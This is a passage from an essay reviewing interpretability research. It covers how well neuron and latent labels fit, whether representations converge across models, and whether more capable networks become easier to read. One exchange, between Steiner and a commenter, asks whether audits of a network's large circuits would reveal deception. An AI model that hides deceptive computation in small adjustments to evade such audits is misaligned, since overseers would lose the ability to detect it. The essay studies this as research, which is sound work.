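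The researchers had trained a word to produce one-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of that word, its list included "lack", which makes little sense to a person. Yet asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median response of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. If one language model labels a neuron and another tests the label, the label could pass because both models use a word in a way that people don't.

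### How short labels mislead

A label based on a unit's strongest activations often fails on its weaker ones. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a latent whose strongest activations are all on text about the Space Shuttle. The latent also activates more weakly on text about other kinds of shuttle and about the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise, which shares its name with a Space Shuttle.

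*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) measured how well labels predict when a latent fires. Predictions that a latent would fire were right 85% of the time, but they caught only 64% of the cases in which it did fire. The paper attributes this to the labels being descriptions of the strongest examples, while the test includes weaker ones.

Labels can also be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, the label will probably mention only "Tom" and still get a perfect score, because the test uses the same data. In an informal check, about half of the labels were almost exactly right and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

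A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a latent's label is accurate. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looked for latents that were more active when GPT-2 small failed to pick out the right name in sentences about one person giving something to another. The clearest difference was in a latent labeled "references to cryptographic keys and key management concepts", a label that had scored 96 out of 100. The sentences had nothing to do with cryptography, though in some of them the object being given was "the keys".

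*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scored labels in several ways, using 1,000 random units from one layer for each test. Clarity measures whether text written to fit the label activates the unit more than ordinary text does. Purity measures whether strong activations are limited to the labelled concept. The last column of the table shows how strongly changing the unit's activation could push the model to write about the concept. All three scores run from 0 to 1. Neuronpedia is a public database of labels.

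| Units in Gemma-2-2B | Source of labels | Clarity | Purity | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| About 16,000 latents | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| About 65,000 latents | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| About 16,000 latents | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| About 65,000 latents | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

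Labels fit the larger dictionary less well, probably because its latents stand for narrower concepts that are harder to put into words. For example, one latent responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was "belt". If this pattern holds generally, splitting a network more finely will make its parts harder to name.

The scores for effect on output are very low, especially for neurons. This is partly because a single neuron may be too weak to change what the model writes about, and the test misses units that suppress a concept. But the labels also describe what triggers a unit, which can be different from how the unit affects the output.

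*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that fires on text about business and competition and makes the model more likely to write about war. Neither description is much use alone, but together they suggest that the unit helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers compared descriptions of trigger and effect for 100 latents, chosen because both descriptions had passed a test. The two were similar for 41 latents. For 23, the effect was a more general version of the trigger. For the other 36, the two differed, and in 13 of those cases they had no clear connection.

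More careful labelling improves descriptions of neurons, but only to a limited extent. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) split each neuron's activity into separate meanings, averaging two to six per neuron depending on the model and layer, and repeatedly revised the description of each meaning. The average correlation between predicted and real activations rose to between 0.39 and 0.66. Squaring these correlations suggests that a typical description accounts for 15% to 44% of the variation, which would be below the 50% threshold OpenAI used in 2023.

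However, comparing scores from different studies is risky. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the text, the choice of examples, the wording and the model that wrote the labels, and attributed most of the variation in scores to such choices.

### Steiner's case for modest ambitions

In *Take 1* (December 2022), Charlie Steiner argued that nobody should rely on turning an advanced AI system into fine-grained pseudocode to make sure it is safe. Steiner accepts that people can understand the curve detectors in InceptionV1, including how they work. One might hope to expand from there, using curves to explain nose shapes, other detectors to explain fur, and both to explain how the network tells dogs from cats.

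Steiner objects that "neural networks leak". Many parts have weak connections to many others, and the network needs those connections to perform well. A few large flows of information account for much of the network's performance, smaller adjustments improve on them, and still smaller ones improve on those. People will understand the large flows and give up on the rest. An audit would then find the most obvious bad behaviour but provide no guarantees about the small adjustments.

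The commenter beren replied that perhaps 20% of the circuits account for 80% of what the network does, and that deception would need coordination across the network, so it should show up in the large circuits. Steiner answered that a lot of important computation goes into the last 0.01 bits of a language model's loss. If that means 0.01 bits per token, an improvement of that size makes a 1,000-token text about 1,000 times as probable under the model.

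Steiner also predicted that swapping a network's representations of dogs and cats would work unreliably, because some information would get through by other routes. Later results are mixed. Swapping Texas for California worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the prompt was among the minority that the researchers could explain. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a more typical result, in which fifteen latents that respond to particular names account for only 31% of the variation in the activations studied. Saying that an activation "represents Mary" therefore leaves out most of it. Some of the remaining variation may not matter, but nobody can tell which parts without understanding them.

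If Steiner is right, unfamiliar concepts are also most likely to be found among the small adjustments. A strong feature such as "Texas" is useful in many situations, which is also why people have a word for it, but a slight correction that helps in a few odd contexts is much less likely to have a name.

Sharkey and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson from the difference between human and machine concepts, arguing that it makes reverse engineering necessary. Someone who searches a network for deception or honesty can find only concepts they already have, so discovering unfamiliar ones requires starting from the network's parts. The two views are compatible, because a method can be necessary and still fail. Even when researchers start from the parts, Sharkey and colleagues point out, they may project their own concepts onto a unit when they label it from the examples that activate it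 most strongly.

### Whether people can coin enough concepts

One reply is that people can coin new concepts for networks, as they have for other sciences. Physicists developed the concept of entropy in the nineteenth century, and students now learn it in a few lectures. New concepts don't have to be intuitive. Quantum spin resembles nothing in everyday life, but physicists can reason about it with mathematics. Interpretability researchers have already coined terms such as "induction head".

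This is a good reason to doubt that any particular concept is beyond human understanding. It is less convincing for a whole network, because a science usually has a small number of concepts that each explain a lot. If 1% of the 3.3 million neuron poles in Qwen3-32B each needed a new concept, people would have to learn 33,000 new concepts, roughly the vocabulary of an educated adult. New words survive only if people can use them in many situations, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim point out, so a word for a concept that matters in one sentence out of a million would never catch on.

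The number could be much smaller if many unfamiliar concepts belong to feature families. It could also be larger, because a concept with a familiar label can cover different cases than people expect. Cammarata estimates that 2 to 4% of poles are not yet understood, but that doesn't determine the number, since some of those poles may only need more work.

Researchers could study this by adapting the AlphaZero experiment to a language model. They would show people text that activates an unlabelled neuron, then ask them to predict which new passages activate it. People who succeeded would have learned the concept, even if they couldn't put it into words.

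## Whether more capable networks become easier to read

In 2019, Chris Olah was drawing a curve of how readable he expected neural networks to be as they became more capable. Evan Hubinger described the curve in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after long exchanges with Olah, but warned that he was interpreting Olah's beliefs. The curve is a guess about a trend and isn't fitted to measurements.

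The first two columns below give the conjecture. The last gives what researchers should find if it is right.

| Capability | Concepts inside the network | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| Very low, as in linear regression | A few coefficients | Anyone can read the whole model |
| Low to moderate | Confused concepts that don't quite match anything | Labels predict badly, whoever writes them |
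| Rising to about human level | Crisper and more like human concepts | Labels become more accurate as models improve |
| Beyond human level | Crisp but alien | Units behave consistently, but people have no words for them |

As an example of readability rising with capability, Olah said that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image network. Hubinger thought readability might fall at the end only because human readers are limited. If AI systems helped them, readability might keep rising or level off.

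The explanation for the confused middle is that small networks lack the capacity to express all the concepts they need. *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*, a 2021 essay, similarly argues that a network with too few neurons has to fit several concepts into each, so larger networks plausibly have fewer polysemantic neurons. But larger networks also learn more features, which weakens this argument. A network with ten times as many neurons and twenty times as many features would have twice as many features per neuron.

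### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The rising part of the curve would make sense if better models are all approaching the same concepts, and those concepts are roughly ours. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue for the first condition, proposing that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real objects. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the world that produced them.

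Huh and colleagues compare two models by checking which items have similar activations in each. They don't compare the activations number by number because the models may have different numbers of neurons. For every item, they find its k nearest neighbours in each model and calculate the fraction that appear in both lists. The score is the average of these fractions, from 0 to 1.

Suppose an image model sees six photographs, a language model reads their captions, and k is 2:

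| Item | Neighbours in the image model | Neighbours in the language model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog, wolf | Dog, wolf | 1 |
| Dog | Wolf, cat | Cat, sled | 0.5 |
| Wolf | Dog, cat | Dog, cat | 1 |
| Sled | Car, bus | Dog, wolf | 0 |
| Car | Bus, sled | Bus, sled | 1 |
| Bus | Car, sled | Car, dog | 0.5 |

The score is 4 divided by 6, or 0.67. Unrelated models would score 0.4 on average, because each list contains two of the five other items. The score does not measure how far away the neighbours are.

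Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models using 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks had internal representations more similar to one another's, while those of weak models differed in many ways. The team then compared language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with vision models trained in several ways, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more similar its representations were to those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear.

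The agreement was still modest. With k set to 10, the highest score was 0.16, so the two models shared between one and two of an item's ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks' representations to converge as the networks become more capable. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A larger model is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, which rules out many complex ones.

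They also prove convergence in an idealized world made of discrete events. The learner they consider has to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. Its best strategy is to make the dot product of two vectors equal, up to a constant, to the pointwise mutual information of the observations:

PMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. For example, if each occurs in 10% of moments and both occur in 5%, they coincide five times as often as chance predicts, and the PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, pictures coincide as often as the matching sentences do. A learner that sees only pictures and one that sees only sentences then arrive at the same dot products.

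Real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example that no photograph is equivalent to "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that agreement will rise only to the extent that the two kinds of data share information, and they found that longer captions raised it.

### How much of the agreement holds up

Some of the original evidence was weaker than it looked, because larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*). One common measure, CKA, compares all the pairwise similarities in two models at once, and its score for unrelated data rises with the number of dimensions. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their best match tends to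 be higher even if their representations are unrelated.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the whole analysis, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging only on which items are close together, not on the overall layout.

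Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the comparison of neighbours. With only 1,024 pictures, a model's nearest neighbour may be a poor match because nothing closer is available, and two models can agree simply because they have the same few options. When they searched among 15 million items, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Both models found closer neighbours, but not the same ones. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's neighbour might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car.

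The score stayed stable when k grew with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1% of items. Vision and language models therefore agree on broad categories. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. The trend with ability also looked weaker in newer language models. It partly continued on tests close to predicting text but levelled off on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

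*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) argues that the agreement isn't only local. It finds that when all the items in each model are linked into the shortest possible network, better models share more of the links. But this trend weakens as the comparison becomes stricter about the lengths of the links.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in October, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, that these studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strength. In You and colleagues' test, about 88% of the links that models share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the test mostly repeats the neighbour score. The correction for choosing the best pair of layers can remove the CKA trend. Some of the trend survives at fixed layers, so Shi and colleagues consider it an open question whether the overall layout converges.

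They also attribute the fall in Koepke and colleagues' scores at least partly to scale, since an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer among 15 million items than among 1,024. They are right, but the difference between kinds of data remains. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of items in the same way for pairs of vision models or pairs of language models, the scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Two models of the same kind agree about fine details on which a vision model and a language model mostly differ.

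### Translation without paired examples

Translating between text models provides further evidence that they agree. An embedding model turns a passage into a vector, and two models' vectors normally have nothing obvious in common. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator, vec2vec, on vectors for a million passages from one model and vectors for a million different passages from the other, so it never saw the same passage from both.

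Training imposed three main requirements. A second network had to be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones. Translating a vector into the other model's space and back had to return the original. Vectors that were similar before translation had to remain similar afterwards.

In one test, the translator converted vectors from a model called Granite into vectors for another called GTR. Out of 8,192 candidates, the one nearest the translation was the correct match 99% of the time. Without translation, the rate was zero. This is much finer agreement than a few shared neighbours, and the translator couldn't have memorised the matches, because its training data included none.

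The translations were less reliable on unfamiliar text. On medical records, the success rate for translating Granite to GTR fell to 60%, and for one other pair it was 1%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. They limit their hypothesis to models with the same purpose and the same kind of data, which fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that agreement is strongest among such models.

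### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason people and machines might arrive at the same concepts. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes an abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room needs to know only a few quantities, such as its temperature. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are such summaries and that many different kinds of mind converge on roughly the same ones.

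Several results support parts of this idea. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project update* formally states the Telephone Theorem, which describes information passing along a chain where each stage depends only on the one before. As in the children's game, most of the message gets lost. In the limit of an infinitely long chain, only information that each stage passes on perfectly still connects the beginning to the end. Physical quantities that never change, such as total energy, are an example. The theorem doesn't establish how much information survives a chain of ordinary length.

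*Natural Latents* (2025) examines when one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's. A latent is a hidden quantity that an agent uses to explain what it observes. Suppose two people each watch half of a long series of bent-coin tosses. The latent here is the coin's bias. Once you know the bias, seeing one half of the tosses doesn't help you predict the other. Either half is also enough to work out the bias almost exactly.

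In the ideal case, where each half reveals the bias exactly, the argument is short:

1. Let L be any other quantity that fully explains the connection between the halves. Given L, the two halves are independent.
2. The bias can be calculated from the first half alone and also from the second half alone. Given L, these two calculations must therefore be independent of each other.
3. They always give the same answer. Two quantities that are independent and always equal can't vary, so L fixes the bias.

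Anyone who explains the connection between the halves must therefore have the bias somewhere in their theory, whatever they call it. This guarantees translation, but only when both agents make the same predictions and such a quantity exists. Many real quantities satisfy the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and a co-author thought they had proved that whenever a looser kind of natural latent exists, the neater kind does too, but an update to the forum post announcing *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in the proof.

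Nobody has proved that trained networks learn natural latents, or that most human concepts are natural latents. *Natural Latents* offers an intuitive argument that a system with limited room for information would tend to learn them. *Natural Abstractions*, a long review by other researchers, reconstructed several proofs and criticized the research programme's progress. Wentworth largely accepted its criticism that several key claims lacked theoretical support.

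### Why agreement doesn't make the parts readable

None of the evidence for convergence so far establishes that a model's parts become readable. This is a separate claim from models agreeing with one another or with humans, though people often treat the three as one.

This is because rotating a network's activations can make its neurons unreadable without changing the score. If one neuron stands for "cat" and another for "car", a 45° rotation makes each neuron respond to both. The distance between any two inputs stays the same, so the original and rotated networks have identical nearest neighbours and score 1.

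Natural latents have the same limitation, because the argument guarantees only that one can calculate the bias from L. The calculation might be simple, or L might spread the bias over thousands of neurons. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) makes the missing step explicit. It separates the hypothesis of a shared representation from the hypothesis that sparse autoencoders need, which is that only a few concepts are active at once.

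*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that correlations can't solve the disjunction problem. If something in the mind responds to both horses and cows on dark nights, correlation alone can't settle whether it represents "horse" or "horse or cow on a dark night". The same question arises for a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. Finding a matching neuron in a second model would show that the grouping was no accident without explaining what the grouping was.

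Some evidence concerns individual neurons. Huh and colleagues cite Dravid and colleagues' work on "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns in several different vision models. A neuron that recurs across models is more likely to reflect something about the world than a quirk of one training run, so researchers could reuse its label. But many neurons have no known counterparts, and one that recurs may still be hard to describe.

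### Whether better models agree more with people

The evidence on whether better models become more human-like is mixed, but colour is one encouraging case. Huh and colleagues describe earlier research which found that language models trained only on text arrange colour words roughly as people perceive the colours, with orange near red, and that larger models do this better. Huh's team got a similar arrangement by counting how often colours appear near each other in photographs.

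Broader tests have been less encouraging. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (2023), Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues tested whether vision models match people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. They based each model's choice on the distances between its representations of the objects. A model's size and design made essentially no difference to how well it matched people. Its training data and training goal mattered much more.

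Manoj Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) studied a lower-level judgement, which of two distorted images looks more like the original, in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* As image classifiers became more accurate, they agreed more with people up to a point, but among modern networks the more accurate ones agreed less. This rise and fall resembles the end of Olah's curve, but it came well before networks were better than people at vision in general. A more likely explanation is that the best classifiers learn to ignore small distortions that people notice.

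Even close agreement with people wouldn't show that a network's parts are readable. The odd-one-out test uses only distances, so its results also stay the same under rotation. A network could make exactly the same choices as a person while spreading every concept over all its neurons.

### Comparing readability across sizes

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested the third claim in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They showed people images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. They collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine vision models.

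Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand. No newer model was more readable than InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), and some were less readable. InceptionV1 may be more readable than AlexNet, as Olah thought, but the improvement didn't continue in vision models over the following decade. However, the test uses images that produce extreme activations, so a unit could pass even if its ordinary activations were hard to explain.

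OpenAI's 2023 labelling project found a similar trend in language models. The average score for neuron labels tended to fall as models grew, mainly because larger models have more late layers, where the scores were lowest. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues warned that the trend might be a result of their method. A late neuron may have a simple function that is hard to see in the preceding text, like the Titanic neuron that often fires before "boat". The trend is therefore weak evidence that larger models are harder to read.

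Cammarata now claims the opposite, writing in the October essay that bigger models "learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognize in the first place" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter). One example is a neuron for the feeling of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive version. Mowshowitz compares such neurons to German compound words. They are narrow enough to recognize, though each needs a long label.

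Cammarata's experiment with a ten-neuron layer in InceptionV1 is the closest thing to a controlled test of this claim. The neurons were broader than the originals but still readable. If a shortage of capacity produces confused concepts, at least some of these neurons should have been hard to read. The result supports Cammarata's claim about narrowness and counts against Olah's explanation for the middle of the curve, although the experiment covers only one layer of one small network.

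Cammarata's audits also found a larger readable share in Qwen3-32B than in GPT-2 XL, which has about a twentieth as many parameters. But Qwen3-32B is also years newer, was trained on different data and has gated neurons, and the two audits counted different things. For models with up to trillions of parameters, Cammarata reports results similar to those for Qwen3-32B, which would mean that readability levels off.

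Narrower units aren't always easier to label. Labels were a worse fit for the narrower latents in Gemma-2-2B's larger autoencoder dictionary, and very narrow neurons could have the same problem.

The number of unreadable parts can grow even if the share of readable ones rises. Cammarata estimates that Qwen3-32B has roughly 100,000 unexplained poles. A model with ten times as many poles in total would have 330,000 unexplained ones even if the unexplained share fell to 1%.

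### Fractured and entangled representations

Olah's curve is based on the assumption that better-performing networks have better concepts inside. Akarsh Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They compare small networks that each draw a single picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates.

Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues then used ordinary gradient-based training to produce networks that draw practically identical pictures but are very different inside. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network for a skull opens and closes the mouth, while changing a weight in the trained network usually distorts the picture in ways that make no sense.

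Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' representations fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if the network computes one thing in several unconnected pieces, such as drawing the two halves of a symmetrical skull separately. It is entangled if parts that should be independent affect each other. They suspect that large language models have the same problem, and that it could harm the models' creativity and ability to learn new things. But their direct evidence comes from the small networks, and their examples from large models are only suggestive.

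In the convergence debate, Koepke and colleagues cite this research as evidence that networks can behave alike without sharing an internal structure. A benchmark score measures behaviour, so it might keep rising while the network's parts become no easier to read.

One reply is that training on a single picture doesn't reward organization, since a network that has to draw only one skull does no better with a separate control for the mouth. By Huh and colleagues' argument about multiple tasks, this should change as a network learns more, because fewer solutions work for every task at once. Gradient-based training doesn't always fracture a network. It produced InceptionV1's curve detectors, which many later neurons reuse, and the tidy circuit for modular addition.

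Another reply is that the Picbreeder networks had an unusual advantage because users kept breeding from images that led to interesting variations, which favours networks whose weights control meaningful changes. Users also abandoned many lines of images, so the famous ones are not a fair sample of what evolution produces. The comparison may show the value of this kind of selection more than a general defect in gradient-based training.

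Neither reply settles what happens in a large language model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's parallel paths for addition look somewhat fractured, but they divide the work sensibly and researchers could read them. A useful experiment would train small networks to draw 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 related pictures. If the first reply is right, more of their weights should each control one meaningful thing as the number of pictures grows.

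### Comparisons that would test the curve

No published comparison covers the whole curve, and most change several things at once. A fair test of the rising part would use models of different sizes with the same design and training data, and would keep the labelling method, test passages and cutoff for weak activations the same for all of them. Researchers should also label a random network of each size, since labels for large random networks can score surprisingly well.

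Training methods can also affect how readable a network is. *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* points out that dropout discourages a network from giving each concept its own neuron. If training switches off a random 10% of neurons, a concept needs copies in three neurons to be available 99.9% of the time. Comparing an older model trained with dropout to a larger one trained without it could therefore overstate how much size improves readability.

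The samples also have to be large enough. If about 90% of units are readable in each of two models and researchers check 500 units in each, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four percentage points. With 2,000 units in each, that falls to about two.

Size and capability also need separate tests, because Olah's curve is about capability. Checkpoints from one training run have the same number of neurons but differ greatly in ability. If readability rises with training at a fixed size, better concepts are probably the reason, but if it rises only when the model is wider, having more neurons to represent concepts is a more likely explanation.

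The fall at the end is easiest to study in a narrow field, because a language model can be far ahead of people at one task and behind them at another, so its concepts may not all pass the human level at the same time. A chess program such as AlphaZero goes from beginner to far beyond any person in a single training run, and its strength is easy to measure. Researchers could take units from many stages of that run, let strong players study examples for each one, and ask them to predict which new positions would activate it.

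A second AI system should make the same predictions from the same examples. If it succeeds on the late units where the players fail, the concepts are well defined but alien to humans, as Olah expected. If both fail, the units may not represent clear concepts, in which case the fall would not be due to concepts beyond human understanding.
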